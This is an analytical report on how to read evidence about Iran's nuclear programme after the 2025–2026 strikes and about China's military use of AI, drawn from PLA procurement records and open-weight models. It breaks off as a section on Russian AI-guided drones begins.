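Iran called the papers forgeries. Some caution was reasonable, because Israel's government was campaigning against Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, and forged documents had already misled some analysts about Iraq. But inspectors could check the places named in the papers. In 2020, after Iran had kept them out for months, IAEA inspectors took samples at two suspected sites and found traces of undeclared processed uranium, which are much harder to fake than documents.

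In December 2015, before the theft, the IAEA concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003, that some of this work continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. It judged that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. In May 2025 it added that several undeclared sites had belonged to a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. So when inspectors reported "no evidence" of a weapons link in November 2003, Iran had only just suspended such a programme.

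These findings support the central point of the 2007 estimate, but they do not suggest that Iran simply abandoned the programme. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* notes that Israel and some experts believe Iran secretly preserved key parts of it. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan, later ran a military research organisation that employed many of his former staff. A similar concentration of weapons scientists turned out to mean little in Iraq, but it probably means more in Iran, because the archive shows that officials planned to keep the expertise together.

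### What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, using the uranium and machines it has. Weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs.

A country with uranium at 60% has already done nearly all of the work. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are not. At 60% purity, only about 5 of the unwanted atoms remain alongside the 7. To reach 90%, the plant has to remove about 4 more. (Real plants lose some of the useful atoms along the way, which this leaves out.)

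In its last quarterly report before the war of June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 408.6 kg as of 17 May. Most news stories give 440.9 kg. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the war began, and that the IAEA cannot establish how much there is now. Inspectors based the estimate partly on what Iran's plants usually produced.

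The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. The number of bombs' worth in the stock is therefore

440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

which is where the common phrase "up to 10 bombs" comes from. The May figure gives 9.8, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of nine bombs when the war began.

Negotiators designed the 2015 deal to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. By May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

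Breakout time leaves out most of the work of turning uranium into a weapon. A country also needs a working design, people who can make and assemble the parts, perhaps a test, and a missile or aircraft that can carry the weapon. Its leaders must also decide to build one. Estimates from around the start of the June 2025 war of how long Iran would need differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because they cover different amounts of this work.

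| Whose estimate | What it covers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Enriching enough uranium for one bomb | Probably under a week |
| US agencies, according to Miami Herald | Enriching the uranium and building a bomb | About three to six months |
| Netanyahu | Producing a nuclear weapon | A few months to a year |
| US agencies, according to CNN | Producing a weapon and delivering it to a chosen target | Up to three years |

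All four could be true at once. Two analysts who agree to the kilogram on how much uranium Iran has can give estimates that differ by years if one means a crude device in a tunnel and the other means a warhead on a missile.

All of these estimates are also measured from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so an estimate of six months can stay the same for years.

### An imminent weapon or a threshold state

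A threshold state can build a bomb fairly quickly but has not decided to. American analysts placed Iran in this category in 2025, while Netanyahu said it was moving towards a weapon and had to be stopped.

Uranium enriched to 60% is strong evidence against a purely civilian programme, since Iran's only nuclear power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%. But a government would make it whether it wanted a bomb or wanted to look capable of building one to gain leverage for ending sanctions. The evidence that could separate these two explanations concerns work on the weapon itself and orders from Iran's leaders.

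Israeli officials said they had evidence that Iranian scientists had secretly resumed experiments that would be useful for a weapon. American officials reportedly thought the same material showed research that would make a bomb quicker to build if Khamenei ever chose to build one. They had also become somewhat more worried. In a July 2024 report to Congress, US intelligence dropped its usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed for a testable device, and wrote instead that Iran's activities left it better placed to produce one if it chose to.

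The case for alarm was that there might be too little warning. A team designing a weapon needs far less space than an enrichment plant, and Iran had hidden such a team before. If Iran could enrich the uranium in a week and finish the weapon in a few months at hidden sites, a government that waited for proof that Iran had decided to build one might get it too late. Analysts had also badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991.

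Those who considered Iran a threshold state could point out that, as far as American intelligence could tell, it had not restarted its weapons programme in 22 years, even though for the last few of those years it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. They could also point to failed forecasts, such as Netanyahu's 1992 statement to the Israeli parliament that Iran would be able to make a bomb on its own within three to five years. But sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 deal all slowed Iran down, so not every forecast that proved too early was unreasonable.

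The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about which mistake would be worse. Fear of an Iranian bomb can justify acting on a small chance of one, but it does not make a bomb more likely. If the evidence supports only "possible within months of a decision", a politician who calls a weapon imminent is giving the public a different estimate.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the war ended two days later.

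Officials then published very different accounts of the damage.

| Who | When | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June (Washington time) | The enrichment sites were "obliterated" |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked, preliminary) | 24 June | A delay of a few months, with low confidence |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key sites destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
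| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Iran's ability to make weapons set back by many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Late June | Severe damage but not total, with some enrichment possible within months |
| The Pentagon | 2 July | A delay of one to two years |

Ratcliffe and Grossi differed partly because Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding the plants and Grossi about running a few centrifuges. Both may have been right, because Iran would not need another plant like Natanz to enrich its 60% uranium a little further. The Defense Intelligence Agency had good reason for low confidence in its assessment, which it wrote within days, mostly without knowing what had happened underground.

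The officials also had reasons to prefer particular answers. Trump and Netanyahu had ordered the strikes and wanted to call them a success. The White House attacked the leaked assessment, and in August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the head of the agency that had written it. Officials cited a loss of confidence and gave no details. Analysts writing the next damage assessment will probably remember the dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

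American agencies later settled on an estimate that Iran would need about nine months to a year in total to build a bomb, according to the Miami Herald. The estimate before the war was three to six months, so the strikes added roughly six months. The leaked assessment, which the White House had called flat-out wrong, was fairly close to the agencies' later estimate.

### Operation Epic Fury and after

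The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, with the American part of the campaign named Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, Iran intended before the attack to try to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. That is a weaker claim than that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

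By early May, after two months of war and a truce, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb was still nine months to a year. The United States had mainly attacked Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry. Israel had hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant, but few targets were left that bombs could reach. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear work, told reporters that Iran still had all its nuclear material "as far as we know". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the strikes had reduced the danger in a way the estimate does not capture, because an Iran without air defences would struggle to protect a rush to build a bomb.

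The fate of the uranium is still unknown. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, that 265 to 287 kg may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. That would leave at least 74 kg there, enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure, so even a successful raid on Isfahan might not remove the threat. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

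Ynet also reports that the stock could yield material for nine or ten weapons "within weeks". That would presumably require working centrifuges. Bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been running in June 2025, so the breakout time now depends on how many centrifuges Iran has elsewhere, which nobody outside Iran seems to know.

One site of concern is the enrichment plant that inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. Another site of concern is Pickaxe Mountain, which is deeply buried near Natanz. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as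 war escalates?* (2026) describes fresh alarm about it in September and notes that Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb it.

In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed an interim memorandum. Pandey (2026) reports in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* that Grossi expected it to get his staff into the enrichment sites. But by late July American forces were striking Iran again. American analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

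At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium as highly enriched as Iran's, and the agency has now missed about 17 in a row.

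Iran's refusal is weak evidence that it is building a bomb. A government with a secret weapons project would keep inspectors out, but so might a government that feared inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. Iran gives a version of the second reason. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* describes a letter in which Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need to keep the IAEA's work confidential. The reward may also attract false reports, which analysts will have to identify without inspectors' help.

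If Iran had decided to build a bomb as soon as the June 2025 war ended, and the American estimate was right, it could have finished by the summer of 2026. Nobody has reported an Iranian bomb, but this makes it only slightly less likely that Iran made that decision, because it could store an untested bomb without outsiders noticing.

### Whether knowledge can be bombed

After the 2025 strikes, Grossi said "you cannot disinvent" what Iran had learned. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

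Albright's distinction resembles one that two Edinburgh sociologists made thirty years earlier. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit skill. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them later would have to do something like inventing them again.

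They summarised the case in The Independent. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part and turning it into a bomb to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

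Such skill can vanish, as the United States found in the 2000s when it needed more of a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last produced in the 1980s. Government auditors found that the country had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers eventually made the material again, after delays and tens of millions of dollars in extra cost. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, on how "terribly hard" such relearning can be.

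The Nth Country Experiment is evidence on the other side. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the project. The laboratory's experts thought the design credible, but nobody asked the physicists to build it. The experiment shows that a few capable people can get through the theory without a teacher, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is mostly about what comes after the theory.

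Iran's knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon is more vulnerable than its knowledge of how to enrich uranium. Many hundreds of people have run centrifuges there over two decades, and no plausible number of air strikes would kill them all. Far fewer have worked on the weapon itself. The organised weapons programme ended in 2003 and, according to the IAEA, never got past studies, so Iran has less of this knowledge to lose, but fewer people hold it. The half-tonne of records Israel stole shows that Iran wrote a great deal down, and Iran may still have other copies.

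Killing scientists did not stop Iran's enrichment and may have sped it up. Attackers killed four Iranians linked to the nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Most observers blame Israel. Iran roughly doubled its installed centrifuges between early 2010 and late 2013. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament voted to increase enrichment and restrict inspections, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. The effect of the killings on weapon design is harder to judge, because most outsiders think little design work was going on.

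In June 2025 Israel said it had killed at least 14 scientists, among them veterans of the old weapons programme. That is a larger share of a small group, and Albright thinks the killings have made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works as intended. If he is right, estimates of how many months Iran would need to build a bomb may not reflect the damage. A team unsure of its design can still finish a device on time, but its leaders would have more reason to test it, and other countries would almost certainly detect the test.

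Bombs and assassinations also leave untouched much of what a country needs to build a bomb. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, writes that the requirements besides the will include physicists and processing plants, but also money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise thinks that permanently undoing a weapons complex means dismantling its institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people, as well as letting the skills fade. The war may be making it harder to change what the weapons mean to people in Iran. In the week of the IAEA's November report, senior clerics said that Iran should consider leaving the treaty under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons.

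Albright's distinction therefore seems right, though losing know-how usually delays a determined state and makes its work less reliable, and seldom stops it for good. Nobody has shown publicly how long the delay is. The American estimate combines the effects of ruined plants, buried uranium and dead scientists in one figure, and the agencies have not said how much each contributes.

The deaths also remove potential sources of intelligence. Outsiders learned how far the Soviet biological programme had advanced largely from people who had worked in it, and investigators in Iraq interviewed dozens of scientists. If Iran ever opens its records, many of the people who could have explained them will be dead.

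## China's use of AI in its armed forces

Outsiders have far more documents about military AI in China than about nuclear work in Iran. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) discuss AI in journals, PLA units advertise online for software, and new drones appear in parades through Beijing. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the early stages of development, before trained units use a system regularly. Analysts can begin to judge Russia's AI-guided weapons by their results in Ukraine, but they have no combat results for China's military AI because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

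### What Chinese officers write

The PLA divides its modernisation into mechanisation (modern vehicles and weapons), informatisation (data networks that link them) and "intelligentization" (the addition of AI and similar technologies). Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission that commands the PLA, has made intelligentization a top priority. The PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or surpass the American military by mid-century.

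*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., RAND Corporation, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA, along with public statements by senior officers. It finds that the PLA intends to use AI to improve its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the damage. The PLA wants AI at every step, faster data links, and a way to combine information from land, sea, air and space. Official military media also often cover AI in logistics.

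These plans fit the PLA's wider theory of war, which is to paralyse an enemy by striking the networks, sensors and command posts its forces depend on. Another motive, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), is that the PLA's leaders do not much trust their officers' judgement and hope to make up for it with decision-support software, which analyses a situation and suggests what to do.

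Articles of this kind are evidence that the PLA aims to integrate AI, but weak evidence that it has done so, because an officer writing in a military newspaper would praise Xi's priority whether or not his own unit had anything that worked. Admissions of difficulty are better evidence because an officer has less reason to invent problems, although complaining about them can be a way to ask for money. Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that they face major obstacles and that AI may create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

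### Purchase records

Most of what the public knows about the PLA's AI purchases comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. PLA units post notices online when they want to buy something, and often post another when they have chosen a supplier. CSET's researchers collect these notices in bulk, use keyword searches and a language model to find the ones related to AI, and check some of the results by hand.

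A 2021 CSET study covered more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, including 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. (343 is 1.9% of about 18,000, so the percentage presumably refers to a narrower set than the 66,000 records, some of which came from state-owned arms companies.) The PLA mostly bought AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles.

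*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. There were 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 won at least two contracts when subsidiaries' contracts were credited to their parent companies. Of those 338, 243 were companies that did not declare any state ownership. State-owned companies won contracts worth about $747,000 on average, more than four times the average for the others. The largest state-owned winner, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. The leading company without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of a speech-recognition firm, won 20. The study relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, so some of the apparently private ones probably have undisclosed state ties.

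Estimates of spending vary widely with the method. Of the award notices, 2,090 gave a price, totaling $535.5 million over two years. If the remaining contracts were worth as much on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate covered all the PLA's AI spending, whereas the later one covers only the contracts that units published and the researchers found, so the difference is very unlikely to mean that spending fell by three-quarters.

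Between May and December 2023, the PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices. In the same months of 2024 it published 1,249, an increase of 20% (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which seems to be an error), and the total value of the awards rose by 12.5%. Units may have bought more AI, but they may also have published more of their contracts, or started to describe ordinary software as "intelligent" because Xi wanted the armed forces to use AI.

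Probasco and colleagues' 2026 study examined more than 9,000 PLA purchase requests from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications and targeting. Such requests give more detail than award notices about what units want. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Others asked for software that could recognise submarines from sonar data, predict political events from news reports, or translate Ukrainian documents. Most budgets were small, many deadlines were three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues therefore think many of the purchases were experiments, and that the PLA did not expect each one to succeed.

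### From a request to a system in use

A purchase request shows only that a unit wanted something. An award notice also shows that the unit chose a supplier, usually at a stated price, but neither document shows that the product worked or that the unit fielded it. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the requests whether the PLA adopted any of the products or how well the products performed.

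The researchers found roughly three requests for every award notice from the same two years. Units sometimes announce a planned purchase before they ask for bids, so one purchase can produce several documents, and a unit may never publish the award. The ratio therefore does not show that two-thirds of the purchases failed. But WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, did find failed tenders and shortages of suppliers when it studied the PLA's attempts to buy restricted American chips.

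CSET's definition of AI is also broad. The researchers counted a notice if the product might involve AI, and they included data collection and processing. In many of the cyber requests, they could not tell whether the PLA planned to use AI. Some of the space requests asked for "algorithms", which could have meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object that a sensor detects. The researchers usually included these doubtful cases. This was reasonable in a survey of the PLA's interests, but it makes the number of requests a poor measure of how much AI the PLA is buying.

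Secrecy leads to errors in the opposite direction. CSET's data include no classified contracts, and the most important projects are probably classified. An analyst could read about many small experiments and miss a system that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Analysts cannot assume that the two kinds of error cancel out, because nobody outside China knows how large either is.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate what they can do. McFaul and colleagues point out that registered military suppliers can receive subsidies, that the work improves their reputation, and that a company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for unadvertised PLA contracts. A small firm could promise too much to win its first contract. A contract for an "auxiliary decision-support system" might produce software that helps a general plan an attack, or a dashboard that goes unused.

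The PLA could also plant false notices to frighten or mislead foreigners. Doing so thousands of times seems unlikely, because it would waste the time of the civilian companies the PLA is trying to attract. Withholding selected notices would be much easier. The requests that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, and their study does not identify individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check the study's interpretations.

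Repeat orders, maintenance contracts and courses for operators would be much stronger evidence of fielding than another request for a new system, because a unit that had abandoned a prototype would be unlikely to pay for any of them.

### DeepSeek and Qwen on military networks

Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The PLA can install DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen on a network with no internet connection, without signing a contract with the developer. The developer cannot see how soldiers use a downloaded model. By contrast, companies that run their models on their own servers can look for military users, as Anthropic has done with users in China.

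In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI models. The release announcing it, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is almost entirely about American companies that build these models into their products, but the committees also examined PLA purchase notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of these notices.

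| Date of notice | Models requested | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Running on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work on a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on an isolated network |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Writing and checking medical records, and helping with clinical decisions |
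| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems |

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. They concluded from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of communication to Zhipu, but did not report what the two sides discussed. The visitors may have been arranging to use Zhipu's models or checking the company's security.

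Some people have overstated this kind of evidence. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story, turned the purchase notices into a claim that the PLA is "actively using" the models for cyber exercises. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter about the chipmaker Nvidia that DeepSeek was "now integrated" into PLA systems. Even specialists such as McFaul and Bresnick wrote in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) that the PLA was "actively adopting" commercial models, although they conceded in the same article that public purchase documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

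McFaul and Bresnick also cite a notice for a cyber range that includes the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but they date it to March 2025 and place it in Anhui province. It could be for an earlier project whose wording another unit copied, or for the same project, advertised again because the first attempt failed. In the second case, an analyst who counted the two notices as separate evidence of progress would be misreading a setback.

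Chinese officers almost certainly use these models for something, since the models are free and capable and run offline. An analyst could have guessed this without the notices. The notices add useful detail about which tasks the PLA has in mind, but they are weak evidence on whether commanders depend on the models for anything important.

### Parades and exercises

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. The display is evidence of prototypes and perhaps of early production. The public cannot tell how autonomous the vehicles are without seeing their software, because a drone that chooses its own route looks the same as one that a soldier steers remotely.

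Governments also use displays to mislead. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign guests more than once. American analysts predicted a huge bomber fleet that never appeared, and the United States built more bombers in response.

Exercises are better evidence because crews have to operate the equipment. But the public mostly sees what Chinese state media choose to show. In May 2024, for example, state television broadcast footage of a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. The footage is good evidence that soldiers tried the machine, but not that infantry units have it or would want it in battle.

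Even the PLA's own training records may be unreliable. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, examines whether the PLA is ready to fight. It lists falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption in the force. If an American spy stole an authentic report that a brigade had mastered its new AI system, the brigade might still be unable to use the system.

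### The Pentagon's report of December 2025

The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 annual report to Congress on China's military that in 2024 Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. It also wrote that Beijing was continuing to invest in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns.

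This list of uses is much the same as the one CSET found in the purchase requests. Pentagon analysts can read secret reports, so their agreement with CSET adds some support, though they also read public research and may have drawn on the same documents. Investment, like a purchase request, is an early stage and does not show how many units use the results. The report also mostly covers 2024, and models have improved so quickly since then that, by the end of 2026, it should be read as a description of past use.

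### The case that China is moving fast

The PLA is trying AI in every domain of warfare, for tasks ranging from predicting fog at sea to tracking satellites. Deadlines of three to six months let a unit find out quickly whether an idea works and, if it does not, try another. Even if only one request in twenty led to a useful product (a hypothetical rate), more than 9,000 requests would have produced about 450 in two years.

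The PLA can also buy from a strong civilian industry. Chinese companies make some of the world's best language models, drones and facial-recognition systems, and hundreds are willing to work for the military. In 2021 CSET judged that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the American military. Probasco and colleagues warn that the American lead in AI models does not guarantee that American forces will use AI better than the PLA.

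This openness has limits, since many of the requests were open only to companies at least three years old, which excludes some of the most inventive ones. But the PLA has found ways around its own rule. For example, it has asked for DeepSeek's models even though the company was founded in 2023, and an established contractor can presumably install them.

### The case for caution

Meia Nouwens, who studies China's armed forces at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, says that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. Hundreds of small projects may not produce an integrated force. If units buy target-recognition software from different companies, the navy's system may be unable to read the air force's data. The PLA writers whom Wang and colleagues studied seem to understand this, because they heavily emphasize integration and data links.

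Jones and colleagues argue that new equipment does not translate directly into military effectiveness. They think the PLA would probably have trouble getting its services to fight together in a major war, and could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding and striking targets that nobody planned for. PLA units have both a commander and a political commissar, who may disagree or respond slowly in combat. Software that identifies a ship within seconds would be of limited help if the officers then took much longer to agree on whether to fire.

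The weaknesses that Jones and colleagues describe match many of the purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues found. The PLA is weak at anti-submarine warfare, and it published many requests for AI to detect objects underwater. It distrusts its officers' judgement, and it wants software to help them decide. A large number of requests in one area may therefore reflect a weakness that the PLA has recognised, so the areas where it is buying the most AI are not necessarily its strongest. Some of these purchases may fix the problem within a few years.

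Corruption could weaken the PLA's AI. Predictive maintenance was one of the PLA's main uses for AI in 2020, and such software learns from records of past repairs and failures. According to Jones and colleagues, some of the PLA's maintenance records are fabricated. A model trained on them would probably give confident but wrong advice about which aircraft are fit to fly.

Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses because they thought most studies of the PLA concentrate on its strengths, so their report is not a balanced estimate. They also relied partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan and other countries that have dealt with the PLA directly. These interviewees have seen Chinese crews in peacetime and from a distance. They could judge whether a pilot flew well, but would have had little chance to see what software a Chinese headquarters was using.

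The two cases are more compatible than they may seem. The purchase records are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting quickly and widely with AI. The arguments for caution are mostly about integration, on which the records provide little evidence. An analyst could accept both and still be unsure whether the PLA would fight any better with AI than without it.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

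The gap between the best Chinese and American models concerns research and commercial products and is a separate indicator from military strength, although news reports often treat it as a measure of that strength. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. Both estimates could be correct, because a model can be close to its rivals overall but further behind at one kind of work.

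The chairmen of the two House committees wrote in a foreword to the full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their example is a Zhipu model released by September 2026. An American developer reported that the model could build complete exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, about as well as the American model Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Five months is close to Epoch AI's estimate, so the chairmen seem to dispute whether a lead of that length is safe rather than how long it is.

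Neither estimate measures what soldiers can use, because armed forces take time to approve, install and learn a new model. As a rough calculation:

age of the AI in regular use = model gap + time from release to regular use

The age of a force's AI here means how far it lags behind the best American model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the PLA takes 24 months to put a new model into regular use and the American military takes 36. If the best Chinese model is three months behind the best American one, the PLA's AI would be 3 + 24 = 27 months behind, and the American military's would be 36 months behind. China would have the newer AI in the field despite having the weaker AI industry. With a gap of seven months between the models, the PLA's AI would be 31 months behind, still newer than the American military's. Fielding speed matters far more in this example than the gap between the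 models, and nobody has published a reliable figure for fielding speed in China.

PLA units also do not necessarily use the best Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. The numbers are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. DeepSeek's main model at the time had nearly ten times as many parameters as the version the laboratory wanted to run. Smaller models are cheaper to run on an isolated network, but they are usually less capable.

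Many of the AI systems that the PLA wants are not language models. Chinese language models could overtake American ones without making American submarines easier to find, because a program that detects submarines in ocean noise depends on good sonar recordings, which a country has to collect with its own ships and sensors.

The gap also depends partly on American models. The House committees wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and had trained their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. If American companies stopped this, the gap might widen, but the models PLA units had already installed would work as before.

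### What a wrong estimate would lead to

If American officials overestimate the PLA's AI, they may rush their own systems into service with less testing and weaker human control. Chinese analysts would notice and could reasonably conclude that the PLA had to hurry too, creating another security dilemma.

Overestimates can also distort decisions about trade. McFaul and Bresnick use the PLA's purchase requests to argue for tighter controls on American chips. Their argument is stronger for the large computing centres where Chinese companies train their models than for the PLA's own purchases. Customs officers are very unlikely to catch sixteen chips, and officials can learn almost nothing from such a small order about how many chips the PLA needs. Controls that slowed China's AI companies would probably slow the PLA eventually, but they would also cost American companies sales and encourage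 China to make its own chips.

Underestimating China's military AI would be most dangerous in a war over Taiwan. American plans for such a war depend partly on submarines that the PLA has trouble finding. If Chinese sensors and software had improved without American planners noticing, the US Navy might send submarines into waters that were no longer safe. Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception and in ways to confuse Chinese sensors. Because a decoy costs much less than a submarine, some of these measures would be worth buying even if the chance of a Chinese breakthrough were fairly low.

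China and the United States could also misread each other in a crisis. Some PLA units want AI that monitors news and social media and predicts international events. If Chinese commanders relied on such software, they might misread an American warning that diplomats had carefully worded for human readers. Probasco and colleagues want the two governments to discuss how they use these systems, though they think a binding agreement is unlikely.

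China's leaders may find the PLA's AI as hard to judge as foreign analysts do. Suppliers tell them it works, and some training reports are false. Xi has removed many senior commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, and the remaining officers have good reason to be wary of telling him that an expensive new system does not work. If China's leaders believed AI had solved the PLA's problems with command and targeting, they might expect a quick victory over Taiwan and start a war they would otherwise have avoided.

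## Russia's AI-guided weapons in Ukraine

Before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia had announced combat robots, drone swarms and AI assistants for drone crews. Few of them have appeared in the war. Russian forces have instead put machine vision on cheap drones, many of them built from commercial parts, and Ukrainian specialists have taken apart the ones that crashed. The wreckage gives analysts a chance to compare claims about military AI with its use in combat, which they do not have in China's case.

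### What Russia announced before 2022

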